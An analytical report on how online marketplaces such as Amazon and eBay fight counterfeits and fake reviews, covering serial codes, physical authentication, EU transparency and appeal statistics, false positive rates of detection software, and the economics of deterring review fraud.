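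Brands can remove much of what the scans miss. The usual method is notice and takedown, in which a rights owner reports an item and the platform removes it or rejects the report. About 75,000 rights owners have joined eBay's programme, and their reports led to roughly 2.7 million removals in 2025. Amazon goes further with Project Zero, which lets brands delete counterfeit listings themselves. To qualify, a brand must have had at least 90% of its reports accepted over the previous six months, so it could qualify even if Amazon had rejected up to 10% of them.

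Brands have information that scanning software lacks, such as which dealers they supply, and they can buy a suspicious item and examine it. But someone has to search for suspicious listings, which is easier for Nike than for a three-person business.

### Serial codes

Serialisation gives each physical unit its own code, which can be checked before sale or delivery. Amazon runs a serialisation programme called Transparency, which it describes in its *Transparency* guide for sellers.

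1. The brand enrols a product and orders codes. Amazon generates them and records which product each belongs to. The codes don't run in sequence, so a counterfeiter who sees one can't work out the next.
2. The brand puts a different code on every unit, as a small square barcode.
3. Amazon reviews the labelling. The product must pass with 98% accuracy before any protection starts.
4. After that, anyone who wants to offer the product must supply a valid code for it.
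5. Amazon scans the codes on units that arrive at its warehouses. Sellers who ship their own orders submit a code for each one. If a code is missing or belongs to another product, Amazon blocks the unit and investigates.
6. Buyers can scan an Amazon-issued code with a phone to check it themselves.

Codes cost five cents each for the first million in a year and as little as one cent in very large quantities, so the price matters for a cheap phone case but hardly at all for perfume. Labelling can be the bigger burden. According to Amazon's *Transparency FAQ*, brands that use their own serial numbers must mark every unit of the product they make, including units they sell elsewhere.

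This system deals with the counterfeiter on the genuine perfume page, whose bottles have no valid codes. But a valid code shows only that Amazon or the brand issued that number for that product. It doesn't show that the seller obtained the goods lawfully or that the box contains the right product. A stolen pallet of genuine perfume, for example, has valid codes. Amazon therefore needs other evidence even when the code is valid. Packaging World, a trade magazine, reports that Amazon can flag units that no shop ever scanned at the till and ask the seller for an invoice. The code check can also reject authentic goods, because it blocks versions made for sale in other countries.

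Copied codes are a harder problem. Suppose a counterfeiter buys one genuine bottle and prints its code on 1,000 fakes. If Amazon checks only that the code exists, all of them pass. If it retires a code after the first sale, at most one bottle passes, but that bottle may be a fake, and the genuine one would then fail. Retiring codes would also cause trouble when returned items are resold. Amazon's guide doesn't explain what happens when a code appears twice.

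Sellers who ship their own orders have the most opportunity to cheat because Amazon never handles the parcel. A seller could photograph the codes on boxes in a shop, submit them to Amazon and mail counterfeits to buyers. If the counterfeits carried the same codes, a buyer who scanned them might well be told they were valid. I infer this from how the procedure works, and I know of no published count of such cases.

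A counterfeiter can also avoid the codes by choosing a product whose brand has not enrolled it. Amazon says that more than 90,000 brands have joined the programme since 2017 and that it has verified more than 2.7 billion units as genuine. It doesn't say how many units failed or what share of its sales the programme covers. However, according to an older page, Amazon had stopped more than 500,000 suspected counterfeits from shipping by the time about 10,000 brands had joined. That suggests the codes do catch fakes, though some of the failures may have been labelling errors.

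### Inspecting the goods

Physical authentication avoids the problem of copied codes, because an expert examines the item itself. On eBay, a seller of an eligible watch, handbag or pair of sneakers sends it to an authentication centre, which inspects it and forwards it to the buyer. eBay had processed more than 15 million items this way by December 2025. Its chief executive, Jamie Iannone, put the recent pace at about a million a quarter, on a site with 2.5 billion live listings.

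Inspecting cheap goods costs too much, so eBay inspects only items that meet a minimum price. In Britain the minimum is £100 for sneakers, £500 for jewellery and £1,500 for watches, according to eBay. In August 2026 eBay began inspecting American coins priced at $500 or more (eBay, 2026). A counterfeiter can avoid inspection by listing fake sneakers at £95, a price that may also look like a bargain.

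Iannone has said several times that, to his knowledge, no counterfeit has ever passed inspection. In *eBay CEO Triples Down On "No Counterfeits" Claims*, Morton, who runs a trade blog about online selling, gives counterexamples, including a Michael Jordan trading card worth about $23,000 that eBay and the grading company Beckett eventually admitted was fake. Morton also quotes posts from buyers whose watch or handbag passed when they bought it on eBay and failed when they tried to resell it there. The posts are unverified, but if they are accurate, one of the two verdicts on each item was wrong. eBay could measure how often its verdicts conflict by inspecting a random sample of items twice.

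The sneaker reseller StockX takes possession of each item it sells and inspects it in a multi-step process, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *court allows Nike's legal theories and most of its expert testimony* (2024). It used to advertise this process with the words "100% Verified Authentic". In a lawsuit brought by Nike, a federal judge held StockX liable in March 2025 for selling 37 pairs of fake Nikes, four to Nike's investigators and 33 to a single customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *StockX Liable for Selling Fake Nike Shoes, Will Face Jury Trial* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nike, StockX Settle NFT, Counterfeiting Lawsuit Ahead of Trial* (2025) reports that the companies settled that August. The case disproves the 100% claim, but an error rate can't be calculated from the 37 pairs without knowing how many pairs StockX sold or how the investigators chose theirs.

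### What AI changes

Little published evidence shows how often counterfeiters use AI to forge the documents and pictures that marketplaces check. Amazon's report on 2025 describes the company's forgery detection but not how many forged documents it caught or how many involved AI. Forged papers are probably most useful to a seller who needs an invoice to show where stock came from. A forged identity document is harder to use because the applicant has to hold it up on live video. Convincing fake video could weaken that check, although a criminal can already pay someone to appear in person.

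Counterfeiters can use AI-generated product photographs to avoid software that looks for copies of a brand's own pictures, since a new image matches nothing in the registry. The image still has to keep some trace of the logo or design so that buyers recognise the brand. Amazon says its multimodal models catch counterfeits whose sellers have altered or hidden the logo, but it gives no success rate. Counterfeiters selling through a shared product page do not need to supply any pictures.

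Cloned shops are websites that copy a real retailer. A marketplace's seller checks and unit codes don't stop buyers from paying on them. Ireland's consumer regulator has warned about sites of this kind that pose as local retailers and use AI-generated product images. In 2025, Amazon launched an AI system called SENTRIX to find sites that imitate Amazon. Amazon says it now analyses tens of thousands of suspicious web addresses a week, has increased successful takedowns by more than 10%, and can get a reported site removed within a few hours. Criminals may also be building more of these sites.

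Customs officers, who see the parcels, may also help marketplaces catch counterfeits. The US Senate has passed a bill that would let them share details of suspected counterfeit shipments with brands and marketplaces, according to Law360's *Senate OKs Bill Letting CBP Share Counterfeit Shipment Data*. A marketplace could then connect a seized parcel to a seller whose documents and photographs had looked genuine.

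### The 99.9% claim

Amazon says that in 2025 its controls blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. This figure is presumably the number of suspected listings Amazon blocked, divided by the total of those and the ones brands reported first. For example, if Amazon blocked 10 million listings and brands reported 10,000, the figure would be 99.9%.

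Like the totals for removed reviews, this figure leaves out undetected fakes and counts mistaken blocks as successes. If another 5 million fakes went live and neither Amazon nor a brand noticed, the figure would still be 99.9%, although Amazon would have caught only about 67% of fakes. It would also be 99.9% if half of the 10 million blocked listings were genuine, and it would rise to 99.95% if Amazon tightened its filter and blocked another 10 million genuine listings.

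| Company and year | Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | over 99% | suspected infringing listings blocked before a brand reported them |
| Amazon, 2025 | over 99.9% | suspected infringing listings blocked before a brand reported them |
| eBay, 2024 | 99.2% | prohibited-item violations blocked before they appeared |
| eBay, 2025 | 98.2% | prohibited listings blocked when the seller created them |

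The rise in Amazon's figure from 99% to 99.9% could mean a tenth as many reports from brands, ten times as many blocked listings, or a smaller change of either kind, since both figures are minimums. For 2024, Amazon also counted listings it suspected were fraudulent or non-compliant. A brand has no reason to report an unsafe charger from an unknown maker, so each such listing that Amazon blocks raises the figure.

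eBay's figure covers all prohibited goods, including ivory and recalled products. Its fall means that the share of known violations that reached the site rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Either eBay's filters got worse, or its staff and users got better at finding what had slipped through, which would make an improvement look like a failure. A rough version of Amazon's calculation for eBay, using the 56 million blocked listings and the 2.7 million removals after rights owners' reports, gives about 95%. That doesn't show that Amazon has fewer fakes, because the two companies sell different goods and may count suspicion differently.

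Amazon has published better evidence. In its DSA risk assessment, it says that the number of valid notices from registered brands has fallen every year since 2020, even as more brands joined. It doesn't give the numbers, and brands that delete listings through Project Zero may send fewer notices. Amazon also has a team whose goal is to reduce the number of notices. Still, brands know their own products and have a strong incentive to report fakes, so a steady fall is a good sign. Amazon also says that customers complained about counterfeits in fewer than 0.0009% of sales, or nine in a million. Sales are a much better denominator, but customers who don't realise they have bought a fake don't complain.

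Test purchases would avoid most of these problems. The European Commission's evidence against Temu included products that an independent organisation had bought and tested, and a regulator could do the same for branded goods. If testers bought 300 items at random and found no fakes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Confirming a rate of nine in a million would take more than 300,000 purchases, so testers would do better to focus on the brands and products that counterfeiters copy most.

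## How often are honest sellers and reviewers penalised by mistake?

Marketplaces rarely publish a false positive rate, the share of genuine items that their systems wrongly flag, so there are three main sources of less direct evidence. Some companies state how accurate their automated decisions are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many people appeal and how often they win. Academics have measured the errors of detectors that they built or bought. The companies' figures suggest that mistakes run into the millions, but the rate is much harder to estimate.

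### Amazon's 93%

Amazon's *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024) gives both accuracy and appeal figures for July to December 2023. In that period Amazon took 280 million actions on its own initiative in its EU stores, mostly against product listings. Of these, 33 million were fully automated, and Amazon said that 93% of its fully automated decisions were accurate. If the other 7% were mistakes, there were about 2.3 million of them, or roughly 12,500 a day.

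Amazon did not explain what "accurate" meant. Most likely, the software acted 33 million times and was right 93% of the time, which would mean it wrongly blocked about 2.3 million genuine items. In that case 93% is the precision, and 7% is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged items that are genuine. The false positive rate divides the same 2.3 million mistakes by all the genuine items the software examined, a total Amazon didn't give. If the software examined 100 million genuine items, the false positive rate was 2.3%, and if it examined 10 billion, the rate was 0.023%. Since Amazon scans billions of page changes a day, the true rate is probably closer to the lower figure.

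"Decisions" could also include decisions to leave an item alone. The 7% would then include violations the software missed, and nobody could work out how many honest sellers it had penalised by mistake. This reading seems less likely, because Amazon gave the percentage straight after the number of actions.

Either way, the figure covers every kind of rule, from product safety to offensive goods, so the software's accuracy on suspected counterfeits may be higher or lower than 93%. Amazon gave no accuracy figure for the other 247 million actions, which were not fully automated.

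Amazon probably has more precise numbers. It says it tests each automated tool before launch, audits it afterwards and withdraws it if its accuracy falls too low. Its DSA risk assessment says it assesses "both over- and under-enforcement". Cost is probably not why the results are private, because a modest sample would give a precise estimate. If staff checked a random sample of 10,000 automated decisions and found 7% of them wrong, the true error rate would almost certainly lie between 6.5% and 7.5%.

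Amazon's appeal figures are smaller, with 131,821 complaints in the same six months. About 3,500 came from people whose reports it had declined to act on, and the rest from users who objected to action against their uploads. Amazon reversed 36,408 decisions, equal to about 28% of the number of complaints.

This figure counts only people who objected, so it isn't a false positive rate either. Amazon received about one complaint from an affected user for every 2,200 actions it took on its own initiative. If its software made 2.3 million mistakes, appeals corrected fewer than 2% of them. Many of the mistakes were probably minor, since a seller whose listing trips a keyword filter can often reword it and try again. But the gap is too wide for successful appeals to serve as a count of errors.

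### Appeals since then

The DSA lets users contest a platform's decision with that platform for free. In the law's first two years, platforms together reversed almost 50 million decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users had contested 165 million (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), so they won about 30% of the time.

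Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The table shows three shopping services and, for comparison, three platforms where people publish videos and pictures. The last column gives the share of decided complaints that ended in a full or partial reversal.

| Service | Complaints decided or submitted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
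| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

In two years, complaints to Amazon more than tripled, and the share that led it to reverse a decision rose from 28% to 67%. If it decided all 427,067 complaints, it reversed about 287,000 decisions in six months, nearly eight times as many as in late 2023. Its mistakes may not have risen as much, because the new EU reporting template for 2025 counts partial reversals, Amazon may have changed what it records as a complaint, and more sellers may have learned that they can complain. The number of reversals is still large for a company whose software, by its own account, was right 93% of the time.

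A reversed decision may have been reasonable when it was made. Suppose Amazon blocks a perfume because the seller hasn't provided an invoice, and the seller then sends one. Amazon may have been right to act on what it knew, but it still penalised an honest seller. Cases like this may explain part of the very high reversal rates at SHEIN and Google Shopping, where most disputes presumably concern products rather than opinions.

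The reversal rate also depends on who complains, so it can vary widely even when removals are equally accurate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 items, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the wronged users complain and only 1% of the cheats do, it receives 50 valid complaints and 9 invalid ones, and a fair review reverses 85% of the disputed removals. If only 10% of the wronged users complain but 20% of the cheats do, it receives 10 valid complaints and 180 invalid ones, and a fair review reverses 5%.

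YouTube may be closer to the second case. In the second half of 2025 it imposed 1,516,915 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than 90% of the total for all the largest platforms. That could mean that spammers appeal in bulk after losing their channels, although YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded. Its 9.6% covers complaints under the DSA. It excludes disputes over Content ID, the fingerprint-matching system that rights owners use to claim videos containing their work. Those disputes go first to the rights owner who made the claim, so their success rate would not be comparable.

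Sellers and reviewers also can't appeal a mistake they don't know about. KPMG's *Independent practitioner's assurance report concerning Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, the Digital Services Act* covers Amazon's compliance from July 2024 to June 2025. The auditors checked a random sample of the explanations that Amazon must send when it restricts something, and more than 5% lacked the required information about the use of automation. An earlier finding was that some explanations lacked a specific legal ground, and Amazon did not fix this until January 2025. A seller who gets a vague message can't easily tell whether the problem is a missing document, a rival's report or a faulty filter.

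People who complain and lose can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such cases across all the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 of them and went against the platform in 85.5%. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so this doesn't mean that platforms wrongly reject most complaints. But it does show that platforms sometimes uphold wrong decisions, so the reversal rate misses some errors even when people complain.

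Appeals are more useful for noticing changes. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably begun removing more posts that broke no rules, though the appeals can't show how many.

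### Accuracy figures and what they conceal

The standard EU template, which appears in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a collection of legal texts, has rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, but not for the false positive rate. AliExpress, Amazon, Booking.com, SHEIN, Temu, Zalando and Google filed reports for the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's list.

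*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first answers from the EU's eight largest social media platforms. These platforms are mainly for publishing rather than shopping, but they had to fill in the same rows as marketplaces, and most reported near-perfect scores.

The published accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) are enough to calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, as long as the platform calculated all three on the same set of items. Precision and recall give the number of mistakes per violating item, and accuracy gives the share of all items that the software got wrong. Combining them gives the share of violating items in the test, b = (1 − A) / [R(1 − P)/P + 1 − R]. The false positive rate is then F = bR(1 − P) / [P(1 − b)].

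The first three columns below are the platforms' own figures, rounded, and the last two follow from the formulas.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of the test | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% | 6% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
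| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | about 60% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

TikTok's figures make sense only if nearly everything in its test broke the rules, as could happen if it tested its software on videos that were already under suspicion. The 60% would then apply only to the few innocent videos in the test, and TikTok clearly does not delete 60% of all honest videos. YouTube's figures for user content imply that about 1% of the items in its test broke the rules, which is closer to what ordinary uploads might look like. The two companies' accuracy figures can't be compared because, although they use the same terms, they were measured on very different material.

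Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged the figures separately across countries or types of content.

YouTube's row shows that accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance. Its software was 98.9% accurate despite catching only 0.15% of the violating user content, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored the same. Precision is more useful to creators, because it shows that about one in seven flagged items was innocent. These results are approximate because YouTube gave ranges instead of single values.

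Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy indicators published under the DSA "essentially meaningless". He argues that companies should publish precision and recall, which they already calculate for their own use. Several platforms now publish them, but the calculations above suggest that the labels "precision" and "recall" don't help much unless the company also describes what it tested.

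Trujillo and colleagues also found that platforms' own figures can conflict, which is another reason for caution. Platforms must send the EU a record of each moderation decision and also file summary reports, and the two should match. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules, but the EU database held only 0.17 million. LinkedIn and Snapchat had similar gaps.

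How a marketplace is organised also affects which decisions it counts. Zalando, a fashion site, checks every partner's pictures and descriptions before publishing them, according to its *Explanatory Note on Content Moderation* (2026). From January to June 2026 it received 1,269 notices, acted on 391 of them and took 3,182 measures on its own initiative. Those measures concerned customers' profiles and boards, so they apparently leave out any brand whose photographs Zalando wrongly refused before publication and any honest business it turned away as a partner.

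Auditors have checked some of these numbers in a limited way. KPMG repeated Amazon's own validation steps on a random selection of figures from two transparency reports and found them complete and accurate, meaning that the totals matched Amazon's records and its approved method of calculation. KPMG does not describe re-examining blocked listings to see whether the goods were counterfeit, and it gave no opinion on Amazon's algorithms beyond the parts relevant to legal compliance. Deloitte audited SHEIN, according to SHEIN's *Digital Services Act* page. Zalando's first audit, in 2024, ended with a recommendation that the company strengthen its transparency reporting.

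### Why rare fakes produce so many mistakes

Academic researchers can measure a false positive rate because they know which items in their tests are fake. The network model that He and colleagues built caught 79.7% of the products whose sellers had bought reviews and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the others.

At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 products had bought reviews, the model would catch 797 of them and flag 1,449 of the 9,000 honest products, so about 35% of its flags would be right. If only 100 had bought reviews, it would catch 80 of them and flag 1,594 of the 9,900 honest products, so about 5% of its flags would be right. The share falls because the model has far fewer cheats to find but makes about as many mistakes.

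A marketplace can make fewer of these mistakes by acting only on higher scores, but it then misses more cheats. He and colleagues published the network model's results at only one threshold. We can estimate the results at other thresholds by assuming that the scores of honest products and review buyers follow bell curves of the same width, with the review buyers' curve shifted upwards. The two measured rates then determine the distance between the curves. At that distance, a random review buyer would outscore a random honest product 90% of the time. He and colleagues measured 89%, so the assumption is reasonable.

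| False positive rate | Cheats caught | Flags that are right if 10% buy reviews | Flags that are right if 1% buy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.1% (measured) | 80% | 35% | 5% |
| 5% | 57% | 56% | 10% |
| 1% | 31% | 77% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 92% | 51% |

In the bottom row, the marketplace wrongly flags only one honest product in a thousand. If 1% of products buy reviews, it still accuses as many honest sellers as cheats, and it misses 90% of the cheats. The figures in the lower rows are rough, because small departures from a bell curve matter most at the extremes, but the direction of the trend is reliable.

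The 5% figure is probably too pessimistic for Amazon as a whole, because ordinary products seem easier to clear than the close competitors in the test. The fuller model, which also used ratings, text and images, flagged only about 1,300 of 65,000 home and kitchen products. If sellers were buying reviews for 1% of those products and the model caught 83% of them, about 540 of the flags, or roughly 40%, would be correct. That would still be far too low to justify suspending sellers automatically.

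How sure a marketplace should be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly suspending an honest seller does nine times as much damage as leaving a cheat in place, a marketplace should suspend only when it is at least 90% sure. A score that is right a quarter of the time is good enough for sending a case to an investigator, which does the seller almost no harm, or for mild measures such as giving a doubtful review less weight in the ranking. Automatic removal needs stronger evidence, especially for items that people can't easily restore.

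### Who pays for the mistakes

Sellers face the heaviest penalties. In its EU stores in the second half of 2023, Amazon partly suspended its service to users 28 million times, suspended accounts 700,000 times and withheld payments 300,000 times. Many of those penalised were surely fraudsters. If the 7% error rate applied to the account suspensions, 49,000 of them would have been mistakes. Amazon may be much more careful with accounts than with single listings, but it published no separate error rate for account suspensions.

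A wrongly blocked listing costs a seller the sales it would have made that day. A suspended account stops all sales at once, and withheld payments can leave a small business unable to pay for stock it has already ordered, so the delay matters as much as the final decision. Amazon's median time to resolve a complaint in late 2023 was only one day, but the median doesn't show how long the hardest cases took.

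Sellers who still disagreed could go to independent mediation, where the median case took 56 days. Only two sellers in the EU did so in those six months. One case ended in Amazon's favour. In the other, the mediator sided partly with the seller, but Amazon did not follow the recommendation, saying it didn't want to prejudice a court case. SHEIN tells users that the decisions of outside dispute bodies do not bind it. Sellers have six months to complain to SHEIN directly, but an honest business with no income may not last that long.

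The EU template has separate rows for complaints about suspended accounts, limits on earning money and removed content. Comparing these rows would show whether platforms make more mistakes with the harshest penalties. In the second half of 2025, Amazon imposed 384,805 suspensions for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content, and AliExpress imposed 107,859.

Reviewers lose much less than sellers. Amazon doesn't display reviews it strongly suspects are fake, and an honest reviewer whose review is blocked has little reason to complain, if they notice. Most of the harm falls on the seller, who loses genuine praise, and on shoppers, who see fewer honest opinions. Since reviewers can appeal but are rarely the ones harmed, appeals probably undercount wrongly deleted reviews more than any other mistake. Tripadvisor's removal of AI-polished reviews, most of which may have been honest, is a large-scale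 example.

Some honest sellers lose their listings because of dishonest reports, such as a competitor reporting a genuine product as counterfeit. In late 2023, Amazon took action against 3,415 users for repeatedly submitting unfounded notices or complaints. Platforms need some defence against such abuse, but users who fear suspension for complaining too much may not challenge a real mistake.

Honest sellers who compete with cheats are probably most at risk of being penalised by mistake. The fuller model from He and colleagues flagged 11.9% of review buyers' close competitors but only about 2% of home and kitchen products. An honest seller in a niche full of bought reviews may therefore be several times more likely to come under suspicion than an honest seller of home and kitchen goods. The two sets of products came from different collections, though, so the true difference could be smaller.

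A ban on AI-written reviews will probably hit people writing in a second language harder, because they have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Moderation software may also work less well in smaller languages. The DSA tries to expose this by requiring the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country, which can't separate Swedish speakers in Finland from Finnish speakers. Davy points out that some groups are also much more likely to appeal than others, so a group that platforms often penalise by mistake could look well treated in the complaint figures because its members seldom complain.

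## Does enforcement deter fraud?

Fraud is deterred when cheats decide that the next attempt isn't worth the money, whereas deleting a fake review undoes only one deception. Penalties that sometimes hit honest users by mistake are easier to justify if they also discourage fraud. The most detailed data, from Amazon in 2020, suggest that buying reviews was profitable because Amazon deleted them too late. Regulators in the US, Britain and Singapore have since begun to bring cases, but only a few, and nobody has shown that fraud has fallen.

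### The cheat's calculation

Buying fake reviews pays when

G > T + A + B + pL

Here G is the extra profit the reviews bring, T is the cost of writing them, A is the cost of the accounts that post them, and B is the cost of any purchases. p is the chance of being caught, and L is what the cheat then loses. AI cuts T to almost nothing. It also lowers A, because an account's reviewing history is mostly text, and it may lower p where filters rely on wording. It has no direct effect on B or L.

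On Amazon, B is by far the largest cost. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines what sellers paid and gained on about 1,500 products for which they had recruited reviewers on Facebook. According to *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of an early version of the study, sellers refunded the price and typically covered PayPal's fee and any sales tax. About 15% also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

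The average price was $33. Suppose such a product costs $10 to make and deliver, Amazon keeps 15% of the price, sales tax is 8% and PayPal charges 3%. The seller refunds the buyer's $33, so each bought review costs the seller $10 for the product, about $5 in Amazon fees, $2.60 in tax and $1 to PayPal, or roughly $19 in all. A genuine sale earns about $18, so each bought review has to bring in about one extra genuine sale to pay for itself. If writing the review used to cost $1 in labor, free AI text cuts the total cost by only about 5%.

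Fraudsters don't have to pay for a purchase on sites where people can post reviews without buying. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a Singapore broker, Julian Tung, who sold review packages for S$139 to S$219 to about 100 businesses, including hair studios and funeral companies. According to the country's competition and consumer regulator, his software used a client's existing four- and five-star Google reviews to generate new ones, with local details, varied styles and small imperfections. Some described early doubts before a happy ending. Tung still had to recruit people on Telegram and pay them to post the reviews from their accounts.

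Tung also offered to replace reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the number bought. If a platform deletes a share d of the fakes, each surviving one costs 1/(1 − d) times as much. Deleting half of them doubles the cost, and deleting 90% multiplies it by ten. At 90% deletion, the $19 Amazon review costs $190, which takes more than ten extra sales to earn back, while a review that costs 50 cents to generate and post costs $5. Deletion is therefore a weak deterrent against cheap fakes, and AI lowers the cost of producing them.

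### What deletion did on Amazon

Davide Proserpio said in *Study examines the impact of fake online reviews on sales* (2022) that Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of the reviews on products whose sellers were seen buying reviews, after an average lag of over 100 days. The median lag was 53 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had stopped recruiting long before their reviews disappeared. By one count, Amazon deleted 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing products. It was evidently targeting the right products, though some of the deleted reviews were probably genuine.

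How quickly Amazon deletes a fake review can determine whether buying it is profitable. Suppose a review costs the seller $19 and brings one extra sale every two weeks. If Amazon deletes it after 53 days, it has earned about $68. If Amazon deletes it after two weeks, it has earned $18 and the seller has lost a dollar. The sales rate is hypothetical, but the seller keeps whatever a fake review earns before Amazon deletes it.

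*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank on Amazon by about 16%. Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising while they were recruiting reviewers, so the researchers needed a comparison to show that the reviews caused the extra sales. In mid-March 2020, Amazon temporarily began deleting reviews at a much higher rate than normal. Some sellers had recruited reviewers just before or during this purge, so they paid for reviews but got little or no lasting increase in positive reviews. The researchers used these sellers' products as a control group and compared their change in sales with that of products whose sellers recruited at other times.

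The method assumes that Amazon's choice of products to purge was unrelated to their sales, and that the two groups used similar marketing and had similar sales trends beforehand. He and colleagues checked these assumptions and found that they held. Some doubt remains because the purge coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the US. The calculation accounts for shocks that hit all products in a given week, but not for a surge or slump specific to the control group's products.

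The purge shows that fast deletion can take away most of what a seller pays for, but it did not end the trade. From late March to October 2020, the researchers counted about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, and whenever Facebook deleted some, others soon appeared. A brief, unexpected purge can ruin one campaign without changing what sellers expect from the next.

Disappointed customers also eventually punished the sellers with lower ratings. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars after sellers began recruiting reviewers, then started to fall within two weeks. Once recruiting stopped, they fell from 4.4 to 4.1 over eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose from about 8.5% to more than 13%, and it passed 20% for products less than 60 days old. He and colleagues conclude that the buyers of fake reviews were mostly selling poor products, rather than good ones that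 needed help getting started.

Almost none of these sellers were well-known brands, and more than 80% were based in China. Brett Hollenbeck told UCLA Anderson Review that many Chinese manufacturers who now sell directly on Amazon have less incentive to maintain a strong brand reputation. Those low ratings would hurt a company that hoped to sell the same product for years, but a seller like this can abandon a listing when its rating sinks and start another.

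### Penalties that marketplaces can impose

Marketplaces can do more than delete reviews, and each penalty acts on a different part of the calculation.

| Measure | Term it changes | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting reviews | Lowers G, and raises the cost of each surviving fake | Makes replacement text nearly free |
| Requiring a purchase | Raises B | Nothing |
| Demoting the product in search | Lowers G, and raises L if ordinary sales fall too | Nothing |
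| Showing a public warning | Raises L | Nothing |
| Closing accounts | Raises L for sellers and A for reviewers | Makes a new reviewing history cheaper to build |
| Suing brokers | Raises p and L for brokers, who may charge more | Lets a broker manage with fewer writers |
| Fining sellers | Raises L | May lower p by removing clumsy or copied text |

Demoting a product in search could hurt its seller more than deleting its fake reviews. Products whose sellers bought reviews moved up Amazon's search results and stayed there for at least two months after the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even though Amazon was deleting many of the reviews. He and colleagues suggest lowering a product's position when its fake reviews are removed, which could turn a profitable scheme into a very unprofitable one. But a seller could then sabotage a rival by buying fake reviews for the rival's product, and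 AI would make that cheap on a site that accepts reviews from anyone. Automatic demotion would also penalize honest sellers more heavily when detectors wrongly flag them.

Public warnings suit businesses that can't easily change their name. Yelp and Tripadvisor have put notices on the pages of businesses they caught manipulating reviews. A restaurant has a street address and regular customers, so a warning can cost it far more than it earned from the fake reviews, while an anonymous seller of phone cases can open a new listing.

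In 2025 Google and Amazon gave the CMA undertakings (formal promises) to change how they operate. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, and to block new reviews of them. Amazon agreed to sanctions that include banning sellers. Both said they would ban people who repeatedly post fake reviews. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*, a 2026 press release, also mentions better detection and easier reporting.

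These promises address a gap that the American researchers noticed in 2020, when they did not see Amazon ban any seller or remove any product for buying reviews. Closing an account is a severe penalty for a seller with years of sales on it, but much less so for one who can buy a replacement. Reviewers have even less at stake, since they risk only a reviewing account and can get a free $33 product each time.

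### Brokers, factories and Amazon's counts

Catching one broker can expose all of that broker's customers. Tung used an online dashboard to manage and track the reviews, and the Singapore regulator found about 100 clients and has dealt with 47 so far. If a broker with good records has a 10% chance of being caught in a given year, every client has roughly the same chance, however careful the client is. Sellers who recruit reviewers one at a time by private message don't face this risk.

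AsiaOne reports no fines in the Singapore case. Of the 47 businesses, 45 admitted buying reviews. They must remove the fakes and display an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. For a funeral company, that may well be worse than a modest fine. Tung, who had been in business since 2023 or earlier, must stop selling reviews and publish an apology on his company's website. The regulator is still investigating the two businesses that would not accept its terms.

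Amazon uses civil suits and referrals to the police. It says its Counterfeit Crimes Unit has pursued more than 32,000 "bad actors" in 14 countries since 2020. In 2025, Amazon seized more than 15 million counterfeit products worldwide, and its legal actions shut down more than 100 websites that supported fake reviews and scams. That year, its work with brands and the Chinese police also led to more than 70 raids on makers, suppliers and distributors of counterfeits, some of whom received fines and prison sentences.

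Raids probably deter some counterfeiters, because a factory owner can lose stock and machinery and go to prison. AI doesn't reduce any of those losses. Enforcement counts don't show how many people were deterred. The number of people Amazon pursues can rise because more people are cheating, because it has hired more lawyers or because it has found easier cases. "Pursued" can mean anything from a referral the police ignored to a conviction. A site that closes may also reopen under another name, as the Facebook groups did.

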